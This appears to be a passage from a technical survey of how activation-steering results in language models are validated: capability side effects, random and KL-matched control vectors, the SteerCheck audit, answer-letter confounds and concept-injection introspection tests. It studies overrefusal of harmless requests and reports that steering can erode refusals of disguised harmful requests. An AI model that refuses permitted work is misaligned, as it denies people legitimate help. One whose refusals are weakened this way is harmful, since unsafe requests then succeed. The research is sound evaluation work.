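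The hallucination score rose from 1.86 without steering to about 2.08 with steering in either direction. On two-choice questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the same interventions had moved the answers as intended in 7 of 8 combinations of model and direction. Damage would likely raise the score in both directions, because a damaged model makes more mistakes whichever way the vector points. However, the rise is small, and Raj did not check the judge's scores against human ratings.

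### Three dimensions of specificity

The protected benchmarks measure only one way in which an intervention can be specific. Goyal and Daumé, in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, distinguish three. Their example is overrefusal, in which a model turns down harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. Steering should reduce overrefusal and leave the following intact:

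- general specificity: fluency and unrelated abilities, such as mathematics;
- control specificity: closely related properties, here the refusal of requests that really are harmful;
- robust specificity: the same related properties when the inputs are unlike those used to build the vector.

One study tested five steering methods on four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, using versions designed to keep the models refusing harmful requests. With a difference-of-means vector, the share of harmless requests that the models answered rose by 8 to 32 percentage points.

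General specificity was mostly good. With the same vectors, accuracy on MMLU changed by −0.07 to +0.01. The clearest failure came from a vector optimised directly for compliant answers, which lowered Qwen's accuracy from 0.62 to 0.33. Control specificity was measured by a safety score from 0 to 1 on plainly harmful requests, which changed by −0.10 to +0.05 across all methods and models. Robust specificity failed, because every method made every model less safe on disguised harmful requests, by 0.05 to 0.30.

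Because most of the losses were not statistically significant, Goyal and Daumé conclude that general abilities largely survived. Under Raj's rule, the intervention on Llama 8B would fail, because its 7-point loss on MMLU exceeds even the 5-point budget. Raj accepts an intervention only if the data show that any loss is small, whereas Goyal and Daumé accept one unless the data show a loss. With only 500 questions per test, Goyal and Daumé's approach can easily miss a loss of several points.

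Another of Raj's experiments comes close to testing control specificity by steering one of the seven behaviours and measuring another. It covers all 42 ordered pairs at seven depths in each model. The relative strength is always 0.20, so differences in activation length cannot explain differences between depths. The average change in the other behaviour was about 0.036 at 42% of the model's depth, and between 0.006 and 0.016 at the other depths. The size of the side effects therefore depends on the layer, even at the same relative strength.

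The side effects were only weakly related to the overlap between vectors. The cosine similarity between two vectors had a rank correlation of 0.29 with the change that steering one caused in the other's behaviour. When Raj compared only the sizes of the two, ignoring their signs, the correlation was close to zero. Vectors with a cosine similarity near zero can therefore still interfere with each other's behaviours.

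### Scores that hide broken text

Raj's main behaviour score comes from a forced choice. If z₊ and z₋ are the logits of the answer that shows the behaviour and the answer that doesn't, the score is

π = e^z₊ / (e^z₊ + e^z₋)

This formula ignores every other token the model might produce. An invented example shows what it can hide.

| Model | Matching answer | Opposite answer | All other tokens | Score π |
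|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Strongly steered | 0.0008 | 0.0002 | 0.999 | 0.80 |

If the steered model wrote freely, it would give one of the two answers only once in a thousand attempts. The rest of the time it would write something else, possibly nonsense. Yet the score rises from 0.50 to 0.80, which looks like successful steering.

Damage can also look like a steering effect if it makes the model choose at random. If a model normally picks the sycophantic answer on 20% of questions, choosing at random between two answers would raise this to 50%. Steering in both directions helps check for this, because random choice moves the score towards 50% whatever the sign of α. Random choice cannot explain a score that rises above the unsteered level with one sign and falls below it with the other.

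Multiple-choice benchmarks can also miss this damage, since a model may still choose the right letter when it can no longer write a sensible paragraph. In Raj's free-response test, Llama 3.1 was still writing after 4,096 tokens on 7 of 24 prompts when steered away from refusal, and on 5 of 24 when steered towards hallucination. Both settings had met the 3-point limit during selection. Raj removed these prompts from all conditions before judging, so the judge's averages leave out the most obvious failures.

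Evaluating a steered model on free text detects incoherence only if the scoring penalises it. In AxBench, a language model scores each response 0, 1 or 2 on each of three criteria: how well it includes the concept, how well it follows the instruction and how fluent it is. Wu and colleagues combine the three scores with a harmonic mean, which is low whenever any one of them is low. A response with scores of 2, 2 and 0 gets a combined score of 0, although its ordinary average is 1.33.

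With every steering method, a larger factor lowered the score for following the instruction. The concept score rose and then fell in the earlier layers tested, but roughly kept rising in the later ones. In those later layers, a judge that scored only the concept would have preferred the strongest steering, although it produced the responses least relevant to the request. The instruction score is evidence about relevance and does not directly measure fluency.

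Some outputs that Ronge and colleagues reproduce suggest that the same could happen with fluency. Steering certain coffee features at a factor of 30 turned the text into strings of words such as "beans", "grounds" and "grinder". A judge asked only whether the text is about coffee might give it full marks, even though it isn't a sensible answer.

Perplexity can measure coherence without a judge, but what it measures depends on the text. Raj measures how well the steered model predicts human-written encyclopaedia text, which tests whether it still predicts ordinary language. Goyal and Daumé measure the perplexity of the steered model's own responses. This can miss some failures, because a response that keeps repeating "coffee" is easy to predict and may count as fluent. A separate count of repetitive or unfinished responses would catch these.

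### What side effects prove

A vector that changes the intended behaviour but also harms other abilities may still represent the concept. Suppose a vector represents hallucination, in the sense of making claims without support. Steering a model towards it should produce more wrong answers on MMLU, because a model that makes things up is less accurate on factual questions. Raj's limit would rule out strong steering along this vector even though the vector represents hallucination. The limit tests whether an intervention is usable, not whether the vector represents the concept.

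Concepts can also be entangled in a model because they are related in the world. A direction for formal language might affect how often a model mentions lawyers, and a direction for sadness might affect the weather in its stories. These side effects would be part of how the model uses the concept. Off-distribution activations can also cause side effects, even when the vector is labeled correctly, as Luo and colleagues' repair experiments suggested.

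To distinguish a concept from damage, researchers can check whether the concept predicts the particular side effects. One way is to evoke the concept with ordinary text. If asking a model to play an unreliable narrator lowers its accuracy on the same questions as the hallucination vector does, the loss probably comes from the concept. Damage would instead cause losses on tasks unrelated to the concept, and these would grow with the strength of the steering. Raj's results on WikiText-2 look more like damage, since stronger steering tended to go with worse prediction in each of the four models. But the behaviours that needed the strongest steering may also have differed in other ways, so the correlation alone does not establish the cause.

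Stable benchmark scores are weak evidence that steering has found a concept, because an intervention that does nothing also leaves scores unchanged. Ronge and colleagues raise this objection to earlier tests at the AI company Anthropic, which found that steering factors between −5 and 5 barely changed accuracy on MMLU. They point out that accuracy may have held steady because the features had little influence on the model.

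Steering can have a clear effect on behaviour and do no damage elsewhere even when the feature's label is wrong. Another feature, in layer 29 of Llama 3.1, is labelled "references to coffee". Ronge and colleagues found that it is active on the letters "coff", including in "coffin". They steered against it with a factor of −20 and gave the model a sentence about five people at a funeral lowering something into the ground. The unsteered model wrote about a coffin, while the steered one avoided the word and used others such as "casket". The steered text still made sense, so its quality gave no reason to doubt the label. A researcher who had tried only prompts about drinks could have seen the word "coffee" disappear and taken this as proof that the feature stands for coffee.

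## What random and matched comparison directions can rule out

A vector named after sycophancy may make a model agree with users more often. If most other vectors of the same size do so too, the result is no reason to believe that the vector represents sycophancy. Researchers therefore repeat the experiment with comparison directions, which are random or deliberately mislabelled vectors applied in the same way. If the tested vector has a larger effect, that rules out some rival explanations, and which ones depends on how the researchers built the comparison vectors.

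### Random vectors of equal length

The standard control is a random vector whose entries are drawn from a normal distribution and which is then rescaled to the length of the steering vector. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) uses it to test a direction that changes how often a model declines to answer. The random vectors produced no clear systematic change, and the paper concludes that the effect comes from the steering vector's orientation and not simply from its length. Work on models' reports about their own states, such as *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026), also uses this control.

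A random vector is almost certain to be nearly perpendicular to the tested one. To see why, rotate the space so that the tested direction becomes the first axis. Its cosine similarity with a random unit vector is then the first entry of that random vector. The squares of all d entries add up to 1, and no entry is special, so each square averages 1/d. The cosine therefore has mean 0 and standard deviation

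sd(cos) = 1/√d

In 5,120 dimensions, the cosine between a random direction and the concept vector has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.014. A cosine of 0.1 would be seven standard deviations from the mean, so in practice it never occurs. A concept vector that outperforms a hundred random ones has therefore been compared only with nearly perpendicular directions. A direction with a cosine of 0.3 or 0.5 to the concept vector, perhaps one for another concept, might still work as well.

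Making the comparison vectors exactly perpendicular changes little. *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (2026) took 72 altered prompts on which a model failed and moved an internal state halfway towards its value on the unaltered prompt. This repaired 51.4% of the failures, while random pushes of equal length repaired 2.8% and perpendicular ones 1.6%. The direction of the push therefore matters. But a push straight towards the unaltered prompt's state also brings the model closer to that state than any other push of the same length, and neither control can show whether the effect depends on anything more than that closeness.

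In ablation experiments, a random direction is an even weaker comparison, because it holds on average only 1/d of a vector's squared length, where d is the number of dimensions. Henry (2026), in *Geometric Evolution Maps*, ablated concept directions in 29 models and measured how well the activations still separated texts with a concept from texts without it. The separation fell by an average of 66.3%, compared with 0.07% for random directions. Henry does not treat this ratio of nearly 1,000 to 1 as an effect size, because it depends on the model's width. In a model twice as wide, the random figure would halve and the ratio would double, even if ablating the concept direction had the same effect. Henry also computed the concept directions as differences between the mean activations for the two kinds of text, so they were built from the same separation that the test measured.

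### Equal length is not equal disturbance

Two vectors of equal length can disturb a model's output to very different degrees. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023), a random vector changed GPT-2-XL's next-token probabilities more than an anger vector of the same length did. A fairer control scales the vectors so that they all cause the same general disturbance. This is usually measured by off-target KL, the KL divergence between the model's output probabilities with and without the vector on unrelated prompts.

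For small interventions this quantity has a simple form. Let pᵢ be the original probability of token i, and suppose an intervention adds δᵢ to its logit. The new probabilities are

qᵢ = pᵢe^δᵢ / Σⱼ pⱼe^δⱼ

Putting these into the definition of KL divergence gives

KL(p‖q) = ln(Σ pᵢe^δᵢ) − Σ pᵢδᵢ ≈ ½ Var_p(δ)

For small logit shifts, the disturbance is, to leading order, half the variance of the shifts, with each token weighted by its original probability. Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026) derive this in *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* for vectors added just before the unembedding. They point out that raising every logit by the same amount causes no disturbance, because the probabilities stay the same.

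Suppose two tokens each have a probability of one half. If a vector raises one logit by 0.45 and lowers the other by 0.45, the variance of the logit changes is 0.2025 and the KL divergence is about 0.101 (the exact value is 0.098). If a vector of the same length raises both logits by 0.45, both values are 0. Matching controls by length alone would count these two vectors as equally strong.

At an earlier layer, a steering vector shifts the logits by approximately αJv, where J is again the matrix of derivatives of the logits with respect to the activation. The disturbance becomes

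KL ≈ ½α² vᵀFv, with F = Jᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)J

F is the Fisher information matrix, which records how sensitive the output probabilities are to a push in each direction. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *FishBack*, reach the same result for intermediate layers, and conclude that the cost of a step is its length as measured by this matrix and not its ordinary length. If vᵀFv is four times as large for one vector as for another, pushes of equal length disturb the output four times as much along the first. To match a disturbance κ, the researcher sets

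α = √(2κ / vᵀFv)

The change in a behaviour score s is then, to first order,

Δs ≈ √(2κ) · (v·∇s) / √(vᵀFv)

where ∇s is the direction in which the score rises fastest. The length of v cancels out. What remains is how much each vector changes the behaviour for a given amount of general disturbance, which is what a test of specificity should compare.

The formula holds only for small pushes, so researchers search for the strength that produces the target KL. The match also depends on the prompts they choose. A vector may barely change the model's output on neutral prompts and still damage the model on the prompts used to measure the behaviour.

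### SteerCheck's three families

The most thorough use of this method is an audit from August 2026 by Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *STEERCHECK*. They tested a CAA vector against sycophancy at layer 28 of Qwen3-14B, whose residual stream has 5,120 dimensions. The behaviour score compares the logits of two fixed answers, and the vector raised it by an average of 4.23 over 128 test items. They then ran 960 further interventions, 320 from each of three families:

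- isotropic vectors, which point in random directions of the whole space;
- principal-component vectors, which are random mixtures of the eight directions along which the activations vary most;
- sign-randomised vectors, which they built from the same pairs of examples as the tested vector, after reversing each pair with probability one half (also known as label shuffling).

For every vector, they chose a strength that gave an off-target KL divergence between 0.09 and 0.11 on neutral prompts, without looking at the behaviour score.

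Principal-component vectors are a harder test than isotropic vectors, which mostly point in directions in which activations vary little on ordinary text. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024) addresses a similar problem with comparison vectors that match the mean and covariance of real activations. It also shows that such a comparison can easily go wrong, because directions that happened to include the negative of the current activation changed the output more than directions that did not.

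| | Isotropic | Principal-component | Sign-randomised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95th percentile of the effect | 2.35 | 3.84 | 4.12 |
| Effect at least as large as the tested vector's | 0 of 320 | 0 of 320 | 4 of 320 |
| Adjusted p-value | 0.0093 | 0.0093 | 0.0156 |
| Standard deviation of cosine with the tested vector | 0.014 | 0.338 | 0.577 |
| Share with cosine of 0.5 or more | 0% | 7.8% | 25.3% |

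Families whose vectors were closer in direction to the tested vector had larger effects. Some closeness was unavoidable for the principal-component family, because its vectors were drawn at random from only eight dimensions. In an eight-dimensional space, the cosine between a random vector and any fixed direction has a standard deviation of 1/√8, or 0.354. The measured value was 0.338, so the tested vector must lie almost entirely within those eight dimensions.

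### What label shuffling leaves in place

Assigning random signs to the pair differences may not erase the concept. The reversed pairs largely cancel the others, which makes the average much shorter, but it can still lie along the original direction. If all pairs have exactly the same difference d, any choice of signs gives a multiple of d. After rescaling, every shuffled vector is then the original or its exact reverse, unless the signs cancel completely.

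A less extreme case shows what happens in general. Suppose each pair's difference has a component of 3 along a shared direction u and a component of 4 along its own direction, perpendicular to u and to every other pair's direction. With 100 pairs, the true average has a length of about 3 and lies almost entirely along u. If the signs of the differences are randomized before averaging, the shared components typically leave about 0.3 along u, and the individual components leave 0.4 in other directions. The resulting average is about a sixth as long as the true one, but its typical cosine with u is still 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. Adding more pairs would shrink both parts by the same factor, so the typical cosine would not change.

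Luo, Liang and Xuan summarise this in a number they call A:

A = rms(dᵢ·u) / rms(‖dᵢ‖)

Here rms is the root mean square over the pairs, dᵢ is a pair's difference and u is the direction of the average. In the example, A is 3/5. For the audited vector, A was 0.606, close to the measured spread of 0.577. In simulations of shuffled vectors for 21 combinations of layer, behaviour and model, the spread was always at least 0.44. Those models all belong to two related Qwen series, so other models may differ.

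Shuffling the labels makes the average vector much shorter, which is the clearest sign that the labels carry consistent information. Matching every vector to the same off-target KL discards the original lengths, and this evidence with them. Label shuffling is therefore a demanding comparison, but partly because some of the shuffled vectors are nearly identical to the vector being tested.

### From counts to p-values

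The counts turn into p-values by simple arithmetic. Suppose the tested vector really were just another member of a comparison family. With B comparison vectors, its effect would be equally likely to take any of the B + 1 places in the ranking. If b of them do at least as well, then

p = (b + 1) / (B + 1)

*Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) gives the conditions under which this formula is exact. Many software packages report b/B instead. *Permutation p-values should never be zero* (2016) criticises this practice because b/B understates the p-value by about 1/B and can be exactly zero.

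With ten random vectors, the p-value can't fall below 1/11, or 0.091, however large the effect of the tested vector. Getting below 0.05 takes at least 20. A small number of random vectors can still be informative when the test is repeated across many cases. Henry used ten random directions per case, and the concept direction beat all ten in all 472 combinations of concept and model. Chance cannot explain that result, even though no single case is significant.

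SteerCheck required p-values below 0.01 after Holm's correction for testing three families. The correction multiplies the smallest p-value by 3, the next by 2 and the largest by 1, then raises any result that is lower than the previous one to match it.

| Family | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Isotropic | 1/321 = 0.0031 | 0.0031 × 3 = 0.0093 |
| Principal-component | 1/321 = 0.0031 | 0.0031 × 2 = 0.0062, raised to 0.0093 |
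| Sign-randomised | 5/321 = 0.0156 | 0.0156 × 1 = 0.0156 |

An initial run with 100 vectors per family could not have passed, because 3/101 is 0.0297. In the final run, the tested vector passed against isotropic and principal-component vectors but failed against sign-randomised vectors, with four exceedances. Two exceedances would have given 3/321, which would have passed.

A low p-value does not indicate how large an effect is, and its meaning depends on the family of comparison directions. Rejecting the hypothesis that a CAA vector is a random direction in 5,120 dimensions shows little, because no one believes that hypothesis. Sign randomisation tests a more relevant one, that the labels within each pair are interchangeable, so swapping them would make no systematic difference.

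### Why the verdict was not a refutation

Luo, Liang and Xuan had set a second requirement in advance. Besides the average effect, they looked at the seventh-smallest of the 128 individual effects, to check that the vector did not push a minority of items the wrong way. That effect was −1.50, and the vector failed the requirement against all three families, with corrected p-values between 0.79 and 0.97. A vector had to meet both requirements against every family, so the overall result was a non-pass.

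A vector that does not pass the audit has not been shown to be specific, but it may still be. The audit did not measure how often its second requirement rejects vectors that really are specific, so failing that requirement is hard to interpret. Some vectors can meet it, since a vector for continuing English text in French passed the complete test in two models.

The failure against sign-randomised vectors is weak evidence too. The four that did at least as well as the tested vector had cosines of 0.80 to 0.93 with it. If the tested vector carries the concept, near copies of it should work about as well. Luo, Liang and Xuan still let the verdict stand, because the close alignment does not invalidate the randomisation test and they had committed to its threshold. I think this is right, but the relation between alignment and effect that they worked out afterwards is more useful.

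### How the effect grows with alignment

They sorted the 960 comparison vectors by their cosine with the tested one and averaged the effects in each group.

| Average cosine | Average effect | Share of the tested vector's effect |
|---|---|---|
| −0.88 | −3.40 | −80% |
| −0.49 | −0.70 | −17% |
| 0.00 | 1.23 | 29% |
| 0.12 | 2.31 | 54% |
| 0.30 | 3.07 | 73% |
| 0.49 | 3.60 | 85% |
| 0.69 | 3.84 | 91% |
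| 0.90 | 4.13 | 97% |

A vector with a cosine of 0.3 to the tested direction has only 9% of its squared length along that direction, yet it produced about three quarters of the effect. The experiment can therefore show that the direction matters without showing that the model uses exactly this direction. The result covers one behaviour at one layer of one model, and the groups mix families of vectors that differ in more than their alignment with the tested direction.

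The KL matching itself may explain part of the flatness. Suppose the tested direction disturbs neutral prompts ten times as much as the other directions do at equal length, as measured by vᵀFv. A vector with a cosine of 0.3 then needs a much greater strength to reach the same off-target KL, which also increases its push along the tested direction. By the formula for Δs, if only that part affects the score, the vector has

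0.3 / √(0.09 + 0.91 × 0.1) = 0.71

of the full effect. The factor of ten is invented, but the answer is close to the measured 73%. Matching by KL removes the unfairness of equal length, and in exchange it can amplify a small overlap with the tested direction.

The effect is not zero even when the cosine is zero. Isotropic vectors alone raised the score by an average of 1.12, or 26.5% of the tested vector's effect. Each random vector was as likely to be drawn as its exact reverse, so any effect that changes sign with the vector should average out. The remaining effect must not depend on the sign, as would be the case with damage. *The Rogue Scalpel* reports that steering with random vectors can also weaken a model's refusals, so the baseline is not always zero.

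Damage is still a poor explanation for the tested vector's effect. The vector changed the score by 4.23, and reversing it changed the score by nearly the opposite amount, −3.90. The average of the two, 0.17, is the part of the effect that stays the same under reversal.

### The same controls across seven behaviours

Raj ran similar controls on the 109 settings in the capability-budget study, with 20 comparison vectors of each kind per setting. The steering vectors raised the probability of the intended answer by an average of 0.124. The last column below gives the share of settings in which the steering vector beat the 97.5th percentile of its comparison vectors.

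| Comparison vectors | Average gain | Settings where steering was clearly stronger |
|---|---|---|
| Random, equal length | 0.001 | 96% |
| Random, equal off-target KL | 0.003 | 84% |
| Label-shuffled | 0.001 | 72% |

For the KL matching, Raj used 48 prompts about the other six behaviours and found a suitable strength in 94.7% of attempts.

The averages near zero are less decisive than they look. About half of the label-shuffled vectors point partly towards the behaviour and half away from it, so their effects cancel. A disturbance that always raised the score would also cancel, because Raj counts a rise as a gain when steering towards a behaviour and as a loss when steering away from it. The last column is more informative. In Llama 3.1, the steering vector clearly beat its label-shuffled counterparts in only 53% of settings, as one would expect if many of the shuffled vectors kept much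 of its direction. With 20 vectors the lowest possible p-value is 1/21, so Raj presents these shares as descriptive, not as significance tests.

### Disagreement or correction

None of these controls can distinguish the concept from something that always accompanies it in the training pairs. In SteerCheck's pairs, the truthful answer always began with "No" and the sycophantic one with "Yes". A vector for the word "No", or for contradicting people, would have outperformed random vectors just as a vector for truthfulness would. Label shuffling cannot separate them either, because reversing a pair swaps the concept and the word together.

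Luo, Liang and Xuan tested vectors for Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite on 64 facts, each in two versions. In one version the user states a falsehood, and in the other the user is right. A vector for truthfulness should help in the first case and do no harm in the second. They scored each model by its choice between complete answers and by the likelihood it assigned to correct continuations.

All four combinations of model and score improved when the user was wrong, which is what a paper on such a vector would normally report. In three of them, however, the score for the correct answer fell when the user was right, which fits a general tendency to oppose the user. Qwen's choice score did not fall when the user was right, but the model's accuracy with mistaken users did not improve, going from 79.7% to 78.1%.

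In free text, human raters found that DeepSeek stated the correct fact to mistaken users 17 percentage points more often, with no loss for users who were right. Qwen improved by less than 2 points, too little to distinguish from no effect. The vector therefore did help DeepSeek correct mistaken users when it wrote freely, although the model's answer scores had suggested that the vector only made it oppose them.

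### A concept or an answer letter

Multiple-choice experiments have a similar problem with answer letters. Gao, Peng and colleagues tested for it in *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (August 2026) by keeping a steering vector fixed and changing the answer key. They used NormBank, a dataset of social situations in which an action is taboo, normal or expected. For example, cooking on a boat is expected of the chef but taboo for the engineer.

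The CAA vectors came from prompts in which A meant taboo, B normal and C expected. Under this key, a vector for moving from taboo to expected should favour C over A. If the key is changed so that A means expected, B taboo and C normal, the vector should favour A over B if it carries the concept, but should still favour C over A if it carries the letters.

Of the five ways to rearrange the key, three swap two labels and two move all three. The table averages the published results for each type over four models. Each effect is a change in the difference between two answers' log-likelihoods, minus the effect of random vectors of equal length.

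| Answer key | Effect on the original letters | Effect on the original meanings |
|---|---|---|
| As in training | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| Two labels swapped | 3.63 | 0.92 |
| All three moved | 3.04 | −0.65 |

Under the original key, letters and meanings coincide, so a researcher who tested only that key would have reported a strong effect on social judgement. A simple mixture reproduces the averages if the vector has an effect of 3.6 on the letters and 1.0 on the meanings, and the uninvolved answer stays halfway between the other two. This predicts 4.6 in the first row, 3.6 and 1.0 in the second, and 3.1 and −0.8 in the third. By this rough estimate, the letters account for over three quarters of the original effect. The split is only an average, since the effect on the meanings ranges from 0.02 to 2.18 across individual swaps.

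Further tests varied the order of the rows and replaced the letters with X, Y and Z or with 1, 2 and 3. The effect followed the label's place in the alphabet or number series more than its row on the page, but in every model it was weaker with the new symbols. Llama, Mistral and Gemma followed the symbols more than the meanings, while Qwen followed the meanings more (2.20, compared with 1.55 for the symbols).

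The effect on the answer letters depended heavily on where in the prompt the researchers took the vector from. Their vectors came from the last token before the answer, after the model had read the options, and changed the letters' probability by 0.218. Vectors from the end of the situation description, before the options appeared, changed it by only 0.004.

Gao and colleagues also located the part of each vector responsible for its effect on the letters. They computed which directions most change the letters' logits, then split each vector into a part within the small subspace spanned by those directions and a part outside it. The part inside held 15.4% of the squared length but kept 96.3% of the effect, while the part outside kept 1.0%.

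The part of the vector that changes the answer has a cosine similarity of 0.39 with the whole vector, while the part that has no effect has a cosine similarity of 0.92. Two vectors can therefore point in almost the same direction but differ in the component that changes the answer. SteerCheck found that vectors with a cosine of 0.9 had 97% of the effect, but this result describes its three families and does not hold in general.

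The dependence on letters varies across tasks and models. On MNLI, a task about whether one sentence follows from another, three of the four models followed the letters and Qwen again followed the meanings. On Social Chemistry 101, which asks whether actions are bad, acceptable or good, the combined results favoured the meanings under all five altered keys, but that experiment steered at earlier layers in three of the four models. The NormBank results also slightly favoured the meanings halfway through the models, then favoured the letters at later layers, so the choice of layer may explain some of the difference between the tasks.

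A steering vector can also control free text despite a poor multiple-choice result. Gao and colleagues tested the published CAA sycophancy vectors in two Llama 2 models. In the multiple-choice test, steering lowered the log-likelihood of the sycophantic answer by 0.48 relative to the other answer. In free text, steering raised judges' sycophancy ratings by 1.11 points on a scale from 0 to 10. The effects went in opposite directions, but their sizes are not directly comparable because the two tests used different steering strengths.

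### Which rival each control excludes

| Control | What it can exclude | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Random vector of equal length | Any push of this length has the effect | Unequal disturbance; directions that are not nearly perpendicular |
| Random vector of equal off-target KL | Any equally disruptive push has the effect | Damage that appears only on the tested prompts; a shift towards certain output words |
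| Principal-component vector | Any push along the main directions of variation has the effect | Overlap with another concept that lies along those directions |
| Label-shuffled vector | The examples and the recipe produce the effect without consistent labels | Anything that always accompanies the label, such as the word "No" |
| Ablation of a random direction | Removing any single direction has the effect | Harm from the value written in its place; a direction that many tasks need |
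| Exact reverse of the vector | Damage that does not depend on the sign | Output words and overlapping concepts, which also reverse |
| Mirrored prompts, with the user right or wrong | A general tendency to contradict the user | Other differences between the training pairs |
| Rearranged answer key | A preference for particular answer letters | Overlap with a related concept; a dormant pathway |

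## Concept injection and the model's reports about itself

In concept injection, the researcher steers a model with a concept's vector and asks whether it detects anything. This tests what the model writes about itself, rather than about films, facts or its user as in the experiments described so far. Researchers normally have no known correct answer to a question about a model's internal states, and a model can imitate what people write about their own minds. Here the researcher knows which vector was added and when, and can check the model's report against it.

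### Lindsey's experiment

Most of this work follows an experiment that Anthropic first published in October 2025. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) used a five-step procedure to test nine released versions of Anthropic's model Claude.

1. Ask the model to talk about each of 50 random words, record the residual stream just before it replies, and subtract the average for other words. The difference is the word's concept vector.
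2. Tell the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its activations and will do so on half of the trials.
3. Ask whether it detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about.
4. On injection trials, add a multiple of one concept vector at a single layer, from just before the question to the end of the answer. On control trials, add nothing.
5. Have another model, Claude Sonnet 4, score the answer. An answer succeeds if it claims a detection, names the right concept, makes the claim before mentioning the concept, and is coherent.

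The model has to claim that it detects an injected concept before it writes the word for that concept. Otherwise, it could infer from the out-of-place word in its own text that something is wrong. This happened when Lindsey injected the vector for "amphitheaters" in a late layer. Claude Opus 4.1 began by denying that it detected anything, wrote "amphitheaters" mid-sentence, and then changed its answer.

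Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable of the nine models, succeeded on about 20% of injection trials at the best layer and strength. For Opus 4.1, the best layer was about two-thirds of the way through the model. No released model claimed a detection in 100 control trials. If the true rate of false claims were 3%, 100 trials would produce no false claims about one time in twenty, so false claims must be rare but could still occur.

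Success depended on the strength of the injection. At low strengths Opus 4.1 typically denied detecting anything, and strengths 2 and 4 worked best. Higher strengths produced what Lindsey calls "brain damage". With the vector for "dust", the model described a speck of dust as though it could see one, and with the vector for "vegetables" it said that fruits and vegetables were good for it. At still higher strengths it often wrote garbled text. In one failure, with the vector for "ocean", the model denied any injected thought and then remarked that the ocean was calm.

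### Four things a "yes" can show

When a model answers "yes" on an injection trial, at least four processes could be responsible:

- a general push: the vector makes "yes" more likely whatever the question;
- detection of something abnormal: the answer depends on the model's state being unusual, whether an injection or a strange prompt made it so;
- detection of an injection: the answer depends on someone having changed the activations;
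- identification of the content: the model also recognises which concept the vector stands for.

Steering a model towards "volcanoes" makes it more likely to write "volcanoes" in any reply, including one about injected thoughts, so naming the right word does not by itself show that the model has identified the injected concept. Morris and Plunkett raised this objection in a forum post, and Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026) leave naming out of their tests in *Detecting the Disturbance* for this reason.

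The vector might even cause the "yes" by making the model more likely to talk about volcanoes, since claiming an injected thought gives it an opening to do so. Lindsey tested for this by changing the question to ask the model to talk about a concept of its choice if it detected nothing. Opus 4.1 could then write about volcanoes without claiming a detection, but it still succeeded on 18% of 50 trials. A tendency to mention the concept is therefore unlikely to explain most of the successes.

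### Whether the vector favours "yes" on any question

To look for a general push, Lindsey injected the same vectors while asking unrelated questions that Claude normally answers with "no". The share of "yes" answers did not rise. But counting answers can miss a push, because some questions start much further from "yes" than others. Suppose a vector adds 5 to the logit of "yes" on every question:

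| Question | "Yes" minus "no" before | Probability of "yes" | "Yes" minus "no" after | Probability of "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do you detect an injected thought? | −4 | 1.8% | +1 | 73% |
| An unrelated question | −10 | 0.005% | −5 | 0.7% |

The push is the same in both rows, but only the answer about injected thoughts changes. These invented numbers show why one should compare the logits as well as the answers.

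Hahami and colleagues injected vectors into Llama 3.1 8B at the tokens of one sentence, asked whether the model had detected a thought there, and measured the logit of "YES" minus the logit of "NO". Without an injection, this difference was −3.96. They counted a rise above that baseline as a detection, which gave 97.3% accuracy at layer 0 and the highest injection strength.

But the rise was 3.19 on the question about injected thoughts and 3.22 on factual questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two shifts correlated at 0.999 and differed by 0.01 on average. In this model, a general push toward answering yes accounts for the whole effect. The accuracy figure is also misleading, because a rise of 3.19 from −3.96 still leaves "NO" ahead by 0.77 on average.

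Larger models behave differently. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated Lindsey's experiment with 821 concepts in Qwen3 235B and Llama 3.1 405B. They also asked 20 unrelated questions, with 750 steered trials for each. Without steering, Qwen answered "no" to 18 of these. With steering, it said "yes" in fewer than 3% of trials on 17 of the 18, and in 22.7% on the other, which asked whether it had a special interest in fruits. It answered "yes" to the remaining two questions without steering, but in only 54.0% and 51.5% of steered trials. If steering generally pushed the model towards "yes", it should not have made "yes" less common on those two questions.

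They also applied the unembedding to the residual stream at each layer to compare the probabilities of "yes" and "no". In trials where a model denied an injection, the ratio of "yes" to "no" in the middle layers was often 10 to 1,000 times as high as without steering, before later layers reduced it. Steering mostly left the ratio at or below its normal level on the unrelated questions. This answers the worry about counting, since a general push toward "yes" should have raised the ratio on both kinds of question.

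### Questions with the same framing

A vector may still favour "yes" on prompts that resemble the one about injected thoughts. Lederman and Mahowald kept the framing, in which a researcher makes a change on half of the trials, but asked about other things. At layer 30 and strength 6, steered Qwen answered in 29% of trials that it could feel hands. Asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow, it answered "yes" in 16.3% of its coherent answers, but always "no" without steering. Qwen reported injected thoughts more often than this in the same layers, but the framing could account for a good part of those reports.

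The problem is worse at many other layers. When the researchers steered the model at these layers and asked whether a different model had received an injection, it answered "yes" as often as when they asked about the model itself. The question about the different model came with a short transcript that contained no evidence either way.

At some layers, the model still said "yes" more often about itself than about another model. In an earlier version of the paper, Lederman and Mahowald took this gap as evidence that the model has direct access to its own state, but they have since lost confidence in that reading. The prompt about the other model was much longer, and when they wrote an equally long prompt about the model itself, detection at early layers fell to a similar level. With a short prompt about another model, the model said "yes" far more often, though in many cases still less than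 in the original test. The controls therefore rule out a push toward "yes" on every question, but not a narrower one tied to this kind of prompt.

### Finding the injected sentence

Hahami and colleagues also gave Llama 3.1 8B tasks on which saying "yes" doesn't help. They showed the model ten sentences, injected a vector at the tokens of one, and asked for that sentence's number. They placed the injection in each position in turn to balance out any preference for particular numbers. Accuracy reached 88% at layer 2, where guessing would give 10%. In another test, they injected the vector into two sentences at different strengths and asked which was stronger. The best accuracy was 83%, where guessing would give 50%. On both tasks, the model beat chance mostly when the injection was in an early layer, and accuracy fell to chance in later ones.

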